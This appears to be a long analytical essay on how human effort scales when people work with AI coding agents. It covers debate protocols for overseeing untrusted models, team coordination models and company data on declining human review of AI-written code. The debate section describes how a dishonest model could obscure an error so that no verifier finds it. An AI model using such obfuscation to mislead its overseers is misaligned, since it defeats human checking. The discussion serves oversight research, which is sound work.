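More reviewers help only if they miss different faults. If code contains 100 silent faults and each AI reviewer independently catches half, five reviewers would leave about 3. If 20 of those faults came from a misreading that all the reviewers shared, about 22 would remain, and adding more reviewers would never bring the total below 20. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports this kind of shared error. Agents that failed a task in all five attempts tended to produce the same wrong fix each time, and there were eight tasks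 that no model solved.

AI review makes human effort grow more slowly than the task only if people stop looking at every item. Even with just one short comment per pull request, human effort still grows linearly, though with a much smaller slope. A person could instead check a sample of the changes that the AI reviewers approved. Finding no faults in a sample of 299 would show that fewer than 1 per cent of the approved changes were faulty, however many there were, but it would not rule out five serious faults.

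### Debate with a human judge

Checking only a sample of a legal contract is risky, because a single mistake can be very expensive. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, cite a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. They prove that, under certain assumptions, two competing AI models could let a person judge a long piece of work by looking at only a small, fixed amount of it.

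In the simplest version, model A writes out its whole argument, and model B either accepts it or points to one step that it claims is wrong. The person checks only that step, and B wins if the step is wrong. An honest B can therefore find a mistake and win if A made one, and otherwise has no wrong step to point to. Because B searches the whole argument, the number of human judgments stays constant as the argument gets longer, even when the conclusion depends on every step.

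"Doubly efficient" means that the judge does little work and that an honest model doesn't need much more computation than solving the problem takes. For an argument of T steps, the models' computation grows as T log T. The judge's reading grows only as log T, because identifying a step in a longer argument takes a longer reference. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count this reading in bits. For a computation of a million simple logical operations, the judge needs at most about 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed operation and 3 for its inputs and output.

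People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the 2023 paper also covers judgments that vary at random. Suppose A is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and excludes a study because A estimates a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, a group of people judge the study, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

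The number of judgments now grows as K², where K measures how much the conclusion can change when people's answers shift slightly. If K is 1, shifting the chance of a "yes" on every question by one percentage point moves the chance of a "yes" conclusion by no more than one point, and the number of judgments is constant. But K can grow in proportion to T, in which case debate takes more judgments than checking every step. Debate saves effort only if K grows more slowly than √T.

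A constant number of judgments can still be very large. The published procedure requires 192d² log 100 judgments of the disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, this comes to about 20 million judgments. The researchers checked a version of the proof in Lean that uses different constants. A practical system would need far smaller ones.

The theorem also requires that A can write its argument in steps that a person could judge, even if reading them all would take far too long. Both models must predict people's judgments very accurately. The judgments may vary at random, but the proof doesn't cover questions that people consistently get wrong. People judge debates only during training. Once the models are in use, people trust A's answer unless B objects. The bound applies to each training debate, so 1,000 debates need up to 1,000 times as many judgments.

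B may also have trouble finding the mistake when A doesn't write out every step. A may divide a problem into parts, one of which has a wrong answer that neither model can identify with any feasible amount of computation. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that B estimate the probability that each answer is right instead of picking a wrong one.

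In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally able models, one of them truthful. They prove that a person can verify the work of a single untrusted model if the conclusion would stay the same when a small share ε of the human judgments were wrong. The number of judgments needed is then proportional to 1/ε, whatever the size of the task. Checking 299 items is enough under the same condition. If the conclusion depends on every judgment being right, a verifier without a second model may have to check them all. Debate avoids this by having an opposing model search for errors, but these results are still mathematical proofs about idealised models.

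### Goals that fit on one line

Some goals need almost no human effort at any scale, because a person can state them in a line and a computer can score the result. Liang gives predicting protein structures and optimising chip designs as examples. Open problems in mathematics can also work this way. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents solutions that an internal version of its Astra model found using tokens worth about $2,000. The model then wrote a Lean proof for each. People still worked with the model to turn the arguments into readable papers.

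People may find that they want more than the goal states, as with Liang's app that had to earn $100,000 a year. Liang calls such wishes latent preferences, and they can surface even when the goal is an exact theorem. Anthropic notes that its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Lean has accepted Zhang and colleagues' proof of the Poincaré conjecture, but they do not regard it as finished. They want to remove duplicated code, improve the documentation and make the definitions general enough for other projects to use.

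Some of these preferences could become rules for agents to apply to millions of lines. An instruction to remove duplicated code takes one sentence, and Lean can confirm that the theorem still holds afterwards. It is harder to decide in advance how general a result should be. In one part of the Poincaré proof, the mathematicians restricted an estimate to three dimensions because the proof needed nothing more. They kept a related result in all dimensions because its proof worked upwards from one dimension to the next. A rule to always generalize, or to always keep things simple, would have been wrong for one of the two.

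## Teams of people with agents

When one person's attention limits a project, a manager can add a second person with more agents. Software managers have long had to decide whether to add programmers to a project, and their experience suggests that an extra person also takes up other people's time.

### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. He added programmers to a project that was behind schedule and later concluded that they had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". The rule became known as Brooks's law, though Brooks called it an outrageous oversimplification.

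New programmers need time to learn the project, and experienced ones have to stop work to teach them. A larger team also has more pairs of people who may need to agree. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for five people, 45 for ten and 1,225 for fifty.

Suppose a manager doubles a team of five, and training is the only thing that slows the work. For four weeks, the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of one colleague's time. The larger team then needs four and a half weeks to finish what the original team would have finished in three, and eight weeks to finish what would have taken it ten. The newcomers save time only if the original team had more than six weeks of work left. In every case, the larger team spends 30 more person-weeks on the project.

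### A second person for the 100 modules

In the 100-module program, one person with 11 agents finished in 13 hours and spent 11 hours of attention on the project. Suppose this person still plans the program alone, but a second person then joins, and the two spend half an hour agreeing on how their modules will exchange data. Each takes 50 modules and 11 agents, and an agent combines all the modules at the end.

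The two people finish in 8.5 hours. The time doesn't halve, because three hours stay the same regardless of team size: one for the plan, one for joining the modules and about one of waiting for the agents. Human effort rises from 11 hours to 12 because each person spends half an hour in the conversation.

With more people, suppose that every pair needs its own half-hour conversation, and that several pairs can talk at once.

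| People | Agents | Talking, per person | T (hours) | H (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | None | 13.0 | 11 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.5 hours | 8.5 | 12 |
| 4 | 44 | 1.5 hours | 7.0 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.5 hours | 8.4 | 56 |

Ten people finish at almost the same time as two and spend nearly five times as many hours in total. But if one half-hour meeting of all ten could settle everything, they would finish in about 4.4 hours with 16 hours of attention. The time and attention a large team needs therefore depend heavily on whether people have to agree pair by pair.

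### Liang's team model

Liang assumes that they do. In his model, n people share a task of E decisions, and each person works with agents. The symbol c stands for human effort per decision, the slope in his one-person model. Each person who joins adds a cost β for keeping everyone's intentions consistent, and a cost γτ for integrating the team's output, where τ is how many times faster a person produces output with agents than without. The elapsed time is

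T(n) = cE/n + (β + γτ)n

The first term falls as more people share the work, and the second rises. T is lowest where one more person would add as much coordination as they save in work. Setting the derivative, −cE/n² + β + γτ, to zero gives

n* = √(cE/(β + γτ))

T* = 2√(cE(β + γτ))

The two terms of T are equal at this point, so in the fastest team everyone spends half their time coordinating. Unlike Brooks, Liang leaves out training, so his model describes people who work together from the start.

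He works out four cases for a task of 5,000 decisions. β is 0.5 in all four, and γ is 0.1 except in the case without AI, where it is zero. He chose these values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from real teams. The last column below gives total human effort in hours, calculated with his formula H = cE + (β + γτ)n(n − 1)/2.

| Agents | c | β + γτ | Best team (n*) | T* (hours) | H at n* (hours) |
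|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 7,475 |
| Twofold | 0.5 | 0.7 | 60 | 84 | 3,729 |
| Fivefold | 0.2 | 1.0 | 32 | 63 | 1,484 |
| Tenfold | 0.1 | 1.5 | 18 | 55 | 736 |

Tenfold agents cut human effort by about 90 per cent but elapsed time by only 45 per cent. Elapsed time at the best team size, T*, is proportional to the square root of c × (β + γτ). Tenfold agents reduce c to a tenth but triple the coordination overhead (β + γτ), so the product falls to 0.3 times its old value and T* to √0.3, or about 0.55, times its own. Total effort at the best team size is about 1.5cE regardless of the coordination overhead, so it falls almost as much as c does.

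In the formula for T, each person spends (β + γτ)n hours on coordination, which adds up across the team to about twice the coordination in H. This may be because H counts an hour's conversation between two people as one hour instead of two. If H included both people's time, it would be 9,950 hours without agents and 973 with tenfold agents, still about a tenfold saving in effort.

### The fastest team and the cheapest

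A firm that pays for people's hours would rarely want the fastest team. Liang's formulas give these results for teams of different sizes with tenfold agents.

| People | T (hours) | H (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 108 | 515 |
| 10 | 65 | 568 |
| 18 | 55 | 730 |
| 40 | 73 | 1,670 |

Going from 10 people to 18 cuts elapsed time by 16 per cent and raises human effort by 29 per cent. This helps explain why Liang recommends teams of three to five, although the fastest team in his example is much larger. He writes that five engineers with frontier agents can match 50 without agents. His formula supports this, since the 50 would need 125 hours.

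He also claims that a team of three to five with frontier agents outperforms 20 people with weaker tools. In his model, this depends on how much weaker the tools are. Twenty people with twofold agents take 139 hours. Five people with tenfold agents finish sooner than that, but three people with tenfold agents take 171 hours. Twenty people with fivefold agents take only 70 hours, less than any of the small teams.

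### When elapsed time grows as the square root

Liang presents square-root growth in elapsed time as a benefit of working in parallel. The benefit requires a firm to keep hiring. T* grows as √E because n* also grows as √E, and a team of fixed size takes time in proportion to the task, apart from its fixed coordination cost. With tenfold agents:

| Decisions | T with 18 people (hours) | Best team | T with best team (hours) |
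|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 55 | 18 | 55 |
| 20,000 | 138 | 37 | 110 |
| 500,000 | 2,805 | 183 | 548 |

For the largest task, the team of 183 finishes in a fifth of the time but uses about 74,900 hours of human effort, compared with 50,200 for the team of 18. All the extra hours go to coordination.

### A limit on what faster agents can do

In all four of Liang's cases, c = 1/τ, meaning that agents which make a person ten times as fast also cut the effort per decision to a tenth. Substituting this into the formula for the shortest time gives

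T* = 2√(E(β/τ + γ))

As agents get faster, β/τ shrinks towards zero but γ stays the same, so T* cannot fall below 2√(γE), which is about 45 hours for 5,000 decisions. Agents that are ten times faster already bring T* down to 55 hours, so by this formula further speedups could save only about ten more hours in total.

The limit applies only to teams. The formula adds coordination time even when n is 1, but someone working alone has nobody to coordinate with and needs only cE = E/τ hours. With agents that made a person 112 times as fast, one person could do the 5,000 decisions in just under 45 hours, and still faster agents would reduce the time further. If agents became that fast, giving such a task to one person might be the quickest way to finish it.

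The case without AI also makes agents look slightly less useful than they would under consistent assumptions. People without agents have to integrate their work too, but Liang leaves this work out by setting γ to zero. If γ were 0.1, as in the other cases, the best team without agents would have 91 people and take 110 hours. Tenfold agents would then halve the time.

### Why the best team shrinks

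Liang draws what he calls an AI-era Brooks's law from this model: agents make large teams less efficient because each person produces more for the others to integrate. In his example, the best team size falls from 100 people to 18, but integration explains only part of the fall. Even if γ were zero throughout, agents that made each person ten times as productive would reduce the best team size to 32, because there would be a tenth as much human work to share.

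Integration costs matter more if a firm uses its agents to take on larger projects. With tenfold agents, a project of 50,000 decisions needs as much specification, checking and correction as one of 5,000 did without them. The best team would still be 100 people if γ were zero, but it is 58 with Liang's integration cost. Firms that expand their projects this way, as Gustafson's colleagues expanded their simulations, would therefore have smaller teams only if integration gets harder as agents get faster.

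For a task of fixed size, faster agents may not make integration take longer. Agents that work ten times as fast produce the same modules sooner, so there is no more to integrate. Integration would take longer if the agents also wrote more code for the same purpose. It could also take longer if people compared their work at fixed intervals, because two people who compare once a day can build ten times as much on a misunderstanding before they notice it. They could compare more often, but that takes time too.

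If the integration cost stayed at 0.1 however fast the agents were, the best team with tenfold agents would be 29 people and would finish in 35 hours. Agents might also do some of the integration themselves. If they cut the whole coordination cost in the tenfold case from 1.5 to 0.15, the best team would be larger, at 58 people, and would finish in 17 hours.

Coordination could also take more time than Liang assumes. Suppose everyone has to read everything the team produces, at a hundredth of an hour per decision. In a project of 5,000 decisions, each person then spends 50 hours reading, so T cannot fall below 50 hours. Elapsed time would still grow in proportion to the task, however many people join.

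### Coordination through a hierarchy

In most large organisations, managers combine the work of several people and pass on a summary, so not every pair of people has to coordinate. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs works the same way and takes only 10 rounds. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) explains that combining n numbers takes n − 1 operations and log₂n rounds, rounded up. Elapsed time therefore grows with the logarithm of the task's size, while total work grows linearly.

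*The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) applied this idea to firms. Radner modeled managers as processors of limited capacity and looked for the networks that reach a decision with the fewest managers and the least delay. In his model, managers take time to process each other's messages, so sharing the work reduces the delay but increases the total effort.

*Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) illustrates the trade-off with a small example. Four pieces of information arrive, and a manager needs one unit of time to process each piece or each report from another manager.

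| Arrangement | Delay | Total managers' time | A new batch can start every |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager reads everything | 4 | 4 | 4 units |
| Two managers read two pieces each, and one then reads the other's report | 3 | 5 | 3 units |
| Two managers read two pieces each and report to a third | 4 | 6 | 2 units |

The two-manager arrangement is fastest because the person at the top also reads raw information instead of waiting for reports. The same principle applies to larger groups. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe how to build Radner's fastest hierarchy. P managers each process an equal share of N items. Every even-numbered manager then reports to the odd-numbered manager just before. Those who received reports renumber themselves and repeat the procedure until one manager has the result. If the numbers divide evenly,

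delay = N/P + log₂P

For 1,024 items, the formula gives the delays below. Total time is one unit for each item plus one for each of the P − 1 reports.

| Managers | Delay | Total managers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 68 | 1,039 |
| 64 | 22 | 1,087 |
| 256 | 12 | 1,279 |
| 512 | 11 | 1,535 |

The first 16 managers reduce the delay by 93 per cent and add less than 2 per cent to the total time. Going from 256 managers to 512 reduces the delay by one unit and adds 256 units of work.

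The shape of the hierarchy matters as well as its size. If everyone reports directly to one top manager, the best arrangement has 32 people read 32 items each, after which the top manager reads their 32 reports. This takes 64 units. In general, this kind of hierarchy takes about 2√N units, the same square-root growth as in Liang's model. A regular pyramid, in which every manager above the lowest level has two subordinates, takes 42 units with 63 managers. Radner's hierarchy takes 37 units with only 32 managers. Its organisation chart looks odd because the top manager has five direct subordinates who each combined a different number of reports.

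A firm still has to pay managers who have finished their part. The 512 people in the hierarchy are busy for a total of 1,535 units, but paying all of them for the full 11 units would mean paying for 5,632. Meagher and Van Zandt (1998), in *Managerial costs for one-shot decentralized information processing*, argue for counting the time managers are busy instead of the number of managers. This measure corresponds to human effort, H, and suits a firm whose people can start other work as soon as they finish.

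### Mistakes on the way up

Schulte and Grüner studied a group that has to choose the best of N options by comparing them two at a time, when each comparison can go wrong. They found that a group arranged in Radner's hierarchy chose both faster and better than one in a flat arrangement or a regular pyramid.

The hierarchy picks the best option more often because that option has to win fewer comparisons. Suppose people choose the worse of two options 1 per cent of the time. One person who compares 1,024 options in sequence ends up with the best about 10 per cent of the time, because an option early in the list has to win hundreds of comparisons. In the hierarchy of 512 people, the best option has to win only ten, so it is chosen 90 per cent of the time.

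This result applies when a team chooses among alternatives, such as designs that its agents have proposed. Dividing the comparisons among people doesn't help if they all prefer the wrong kind of design. The result also measures only how often the group chooses the best option, though the second best of 1,024 may be nearly as good.

### A hierarchy for people with agents

If people with agents could coordinate in this way, the second term in Liang's formula for elapsed time would grow much more slowly. Suppose that each round of combining work takes g hours. Then

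T(n) = cE/n + g log₂n

With tenfold agents and g at 1.5 hours, 16 people would make the 5,000 decisions in 37 hours, and 256 people would make them in 14. If one person does the combining at each step, total effort is 523 hours for 16 people and 883 hours for 256. The best team in Liang's model takes 55 hours, with a total effort of 736 hours.

For a task 100 times as large, elapsed time would rise only from 14 hours to about 24, but the firm would need 25,600 people. Logarithmic growth in time requires headcount to grow in proportion to the task, which is even more hiring than square-root growth requires. If the firm kept 256 people, the larger task would take 207 hours. Total effort would be at least 50,000 hours either way.

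The formula also assumes that a report on half the project takes no longer to read than a report on two modules. This is true of sums, because a total is a single number however many numbers went into it. It may not be true of software, because whoever combines the two halves of a program may have to deal with every point at which the halves exchange data.

If reading time grew in proportion to the amount of work behind a report, the last round alone would take time proportional to E, and the hierarchy would lose its advantage. If reading time grew as the square root of that work, each round would take about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and elapsed time would grow as √E. A hierarchy can therefore shorten a project more when people can describe their work to one another more compactly.

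Garicano and Prat describe a result by the economist Jacques Crémer that a firm facing uncertain conditions should group its units into divisions so that transfers between divisions are as predictable as possible. For a program, this suggests giving one person the modules whose requirements keep affecting each other, and splitting modules between people where a fixed data format is enough to connect them. Agents make this easier because one person can take on more modules before needing a colleague.

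Delay also matters when requirements change during the work. Van Zandt compares a firm whose central office allocates resources to all its shops with a firm that has division offices in between. With 1,024 shops and no divisions, the central office works from information 14 periods old. With 32 divisions, each division allocates resources among its own shops using information 9 periods old. Adding the divisions raises the firm's total operations from 3,073 to 3,201, or about 4 per cent. It also increases the age of the central office's information to 18 periods, because the office has to wait for the divisions.

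A team whose agents work quickly may gain more from letting each division make its own decisions. If agents produce ten modules an hour and news of a changed requirement takes two hours to arrive, they can write 20 modules to the old requirement. At one module an hour, they would write only two. But a division can decide alone only on matters that don't affect the others.

### Experts who handle exceptions

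A hierarchy can also save people from having to learn everything. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) considers firms where it is hard to match a problem with someone who can solve it. In his model, production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the others to specialists. In a team with agents, the agents could solve the most common problems, the people directing them could solve the less common ones, and a few experts could solve the rest.

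Suppose that 20 people each complete 10 modules an hour, and one module in 20 raises a legal question about payments. Learning enough law to answer such questions takes 20 hours. Anyone who has learned it needs 6 minutes per question, and explaining a question to an expert takes another 6 minutes of the asker's time. For a project of 10,000 modules, which raises 500 questions:

- If everyone learns the law, the team spends 400 hours learning and 50 hours answering.
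- If one person learns it, the team spends 20 hours learning, 50 hours answering and 50 hours explaining.

The expert saves 330 hours. This saving shrinks as the project grows, because the time spent explaining grows with the project while the time spent learning stays fixed. For a team of 20, the saving disappears at 76,000 modules. Human effort grows linearly with the task under both arrangements, but slightly faster with the expert.

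The expert can also become the limit on elapsed time. Twenty people raise 10 questions an hour, which would keep the expert constantly busy. If the questions came at irregular intervals, the queue would keep growing. With 16 people, the expert would be busy 80 per cent of the time, and a question would wait 24 minutes on average if the intervals and answering times followed exponential distributions. People could attend to their other agents in the meantime, so the wait needn't take much of their attention.

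If agents doubled everyone's pace, one expert could serve only half as many people. The project would still raise 500 questions that take 50 hours to answer, but they would arrive twice as fast. Like Liang's γτ, this makes a team harder to coordinate as agents get faster, but the mechanism is more concrete and the effect is different: T could not fall below 50 hours, while H would not increase. A second expert would lower that minimum to 25 hours but would require another 20 hours of learning.

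### One project or several

All these arrangements are meant to finish one project sooner. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* distinguishes this from hiring managers to handle a faster flow of tasks. In the example with four pieces of information, the three-manager hierarchy finishes a batch no sooner than one manager alone, but it can start a new batch every 2 units of time instead of every 4.

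Three managers who each took whole batches in turn would do better still. They could start a new batch every 1.3 units on average, and they would spend no time reading one another's reports. A hierarchy would need another advantage to beat this, such as managers becoming quicker at one kind of problem.

The same choice arises for two people who have two 100-module programs to deliver. If each takes one program, both programs are ready after 13 hours, and the two people spend 22 hours in total. If they share each program and start planning the second while an agent joins the first, the programs are ready after 8.5 and 16 hours, and they spend 24 hours in total. Sharing makes sense if a customer needs one program urgently. Otherwise, working separately has both programs ready sooner and takes less effort.

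### Effort scaling and organisational scaling

When a team hires more people, anyone who looks only at delivery dates can miss the growth in human effort. One person finishes the 100-module program in 13 hours, and two people finish a 200-module program in 13.5 hours. Elapsed time hardly changes, but human effort doubles from 11 hours to 22.

The table compares effort scaling with organisational scaling. Its examples use 11 agents per person.

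| | Effort scaling | Organisational scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How do total human hours grow with the task? | How do elapsed time and total human hours change as people join? |
| Held fixed | The agents and the way people work with them | The task and the quality of the agents |
| Added | Decisions or modules | People, each with agents |
| Result in Liang's model | H grows in proportion to E | T falls until the team reaches n*, then rises; H rises with every person |
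| Example | From 100 modules to 200, one person's H rises from 11 hours to 21 | From one person to two, T for 100 modules falls from 13 hours to 8.5 and H rises from 11 to 12 |
| Mistake if confused with the other | Assuming that a project must take 100 times as long because it needs 100 times the human hours | Assuming that a project needs less human effort because a larger team finished it sooner |

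## What company data show

Companies keep detailed records of their software, but most measure output or elapsed time. A developer who merges twice as many pull requests as last year may have worked the same hours, worked longer, or left more of the checking to someone else. Researchers have to infer human effort H from traces such as review comments and when people saved their work.

### One firm's target of doubling output

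In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so most firms would probably see smaller gains.

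Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain the whole increase. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. About 12 per cent of the gain appeared when a developer started using AI. The rest built up with use, but its exact size is uncertain because productive developers also use AI more. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

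The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests as a whole, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Some of the extra lines may be wordier code, and the records don't show how much the code accomplished.

Agent work W grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly Claude Code spending per developer rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. Spending per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold.

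### Who checked the extra code

The company also had more developers, so its total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. He and colleagues report that the load per reviewer doubled, which is consistent with these figures. But people stopped reviewing many of the pull requests.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
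|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

Applying these shares to the 3.1-fold growth gives a rough estimate of how much human review increased. Pull requests that a person reviewed rose about 2.4-fold, or 1.6-fold per reviewer. Those with a written human comment rose only about 1.7-fold, while approvals without a comment rose about as fast as the total.

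The number of written reviews grew more slowly than the square root of output. This doesn't show that human effort grew that slowly, because the company chose to check a smaller share of its code, and its agents and review rules changed during the same period.

The time to merge is misleading for a similar reason. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first saved change to the merge, and this figure then fell. For pull requests with a written human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise. The overall figure improved because the company let more pull requests skip written human review, some through automatic approval.

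AI-written pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They drew 9 per cent more comments but no more rounds of revision. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8 per cent more rounds. The number of rounds is only a rough measure of effort, because a round can take a minute or an afternoon.

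Other projects also merge code that nobody but its author has checked. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source pull requests written by people with AI closed faster than those written by either alone, and that most closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with such traces was lower by a median of 8 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The paper calls one group "fleet operators", presumably because they run many agents. The review rate for this group fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 per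 cent.

He and colleagues found no sudden rise in visible faults, although less review could create more work later. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the week after merging AI-written code, authors were more likely to open a bug fix, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost the same amount. These measures miss faults that nobody has found yet. If people find them next year, the hours spent fixing them will be part of the total effort on this year's projects.

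### Longer working hours

The same developers worked somewhat more. Their average number of active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the time between their first and last recorded activity rose from 4.7 to 5.6 hours a day. Multiplying the two gives about 66 hours a month at first and 85 at the end, a rise of 28 per cent. Hours per pull request fell from 3.1 to 1.9.

The span of a day's recorded activity is only a crude estimate of human effort. It includes lunch and unrelated meetings, and it leaves out reading done before the first recorded activity or after the last. Opening more pull requests also tends to lengthen the span, even if the person works no longer. He and colleagues estimate that extra days account for at most a fifth of the rise in output. Even if hours per pull request really fell, that would show only a lower slope, not sublinear growth.

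Work outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent of recorded activity. *Scientific American*'s "AI was supposed to save coders time" reports a similar concern from Multitudes, a firm that analyses the work of software teams. Among more than 500 developers, merged pull requests rose by 27.2 per cent and out-of-hours commits (saved sets of code changes) by 19.6 per cent. But if all commits rose as fast as merged pull requests, the out-of-hours share fell slightly. A developer who saves work more often will record more evening commits without working longer evenings.

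According to Scientific American, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that employees at one American technology company took on more tasks and worked longer after adopting AI, although the company did not require them to use it. Some wrote prompts during lunch, breaks and meetings. This time counts towards H, but most of it would not appear on a timesheet.

### From lines of code to releases

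Pull request counts also don't show how much finished software people get for their effort. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how their output changed.

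The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Synchronous agents write code while the developer watches, and asynchronous agents work alone until they have something to submit. The table gives the percentage increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
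| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | About 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | About 150% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | About 30% |

The widely quoted increases of 180 per cent in commits and 30 per cent in releases are sums across all the tools. The increases of 741 per cent in lines of code and 20 per cent in releases are for synchronous agents alone. Combining the 741 with the 30, or the 180 with the 20, would compare different sets of tools.

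The matching figures average each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. With synchronous agents, commits rose by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active. The rise in releases was 29 per cent for Claude Code but close to zero for GitHub's synchronous agent and OpenAI's Codex, with wide margins of error.

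More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were worse or people didn't find them.

### An elasticity of 0.25

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues treat software as the product of six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with effort such as reviewing and joining. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily that output and effort can replace each other. At zero, a firm needs them in fixed proportions. At 0.25, if reviewing became 10 per cent more expensive relative to code, the firm would use only about 2.5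 per cent less reviewing per unit of code.

Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stage stays the same. The next stage's output then rises by a factor of

G = [θAʳ + (1 − θ)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1 per cent more from the stage before. The best fit was σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75, which makes r equal to −3. However large A becomes, G cannot exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so unlimited code would raise the number of finished files by only about 59 per cent.

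If the elasticity σ were 0.5, r would be −1 and the formula would become G = 1/(0.25 + 0.75/A). This is Amdahl's law with a serial share of 25 per cent, and G approaches 4 as A grows. An elasticity of 0.25 therefore limits G more tightly than Amdahl's law does with the same shares.

The figures in the last column come from applying the formula from one stage to the next, starting with the 228 per cent rise in lines from autocomplete.

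| Stage | Measured gain | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

Even with unlimited code, the gain in releases calculated by the formula would rise only from 9.1 to 9.5 per cent. Writing code faster would be almost useless at that point unless people also put more effort into the later stages or got help with them.

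The elasticity comes from fitting two numbers to five results for autocomplete, mostly from 2022. The fit assumes that both numbers are the same at every stage and that people do not move time saved on writing into reviewing. The formula is much less accurate for agents. It predicts that their 741 per cent rise in lines would raise commits by 32 per cent and releases by 9 per cent, but the measured rises were 109 and 20 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to agents' help with later stages. The 0.25 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much agents can achieve.

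The model also can't show whether human effort grows linearly with the task, because it assumes that doubling every input doubles the output. A project of twice the size therefore needs twice the human effort, as in Liang's linear model. The GitHub data can't be used to test this assumption because they don't record anyone's hours.

### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares agents' running time with people's working time, counting eight hours as a workday. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The ratio had been below one until June.

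This ratio of agent work W to human labour does not show how many agents a researcher can direct. About 25 hours of agent time per researcher per day could come from one agent running day and night, or from three agents running during office hours. The human labour also includes time spent on work that doesn't involve agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June the top 1 per cent of its daily Codex users regularly generated more than 60 agent-hours a day, which takes at least 2.5 agents running around the clock, but it does not report how much attention those agents needed.

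The ratio of agent hours to human hours can be high even when human effort grows linearly with the size of the program. In the 100-module program, the agents work 101 hours and the person works 11, a ratio of 9.2. With 200 modules, the ratio is 9.6, although the person's hours nearly double. OpenAI's ratio could have risen because researchers gave agents more useful work, or because agents repeated more of each other's work.

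### Interventions and minutes of attention

OpenAI also reports that, over the previous six months, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours. A language model estimated these task times.

That result does not mean that longer tasks need more attention per hour. Suppose people intervene at random, on average once for every 8.7 hours of task length. The chance of at least one intervention in a task of t hours is

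1 − e^(−t/8.7)

| Task length | Tasks with an intervention | Average interventions per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% | 0.11 |
| 3 hours | 29% | 0.34 |
| 6 hours | 50% | 0.69 |

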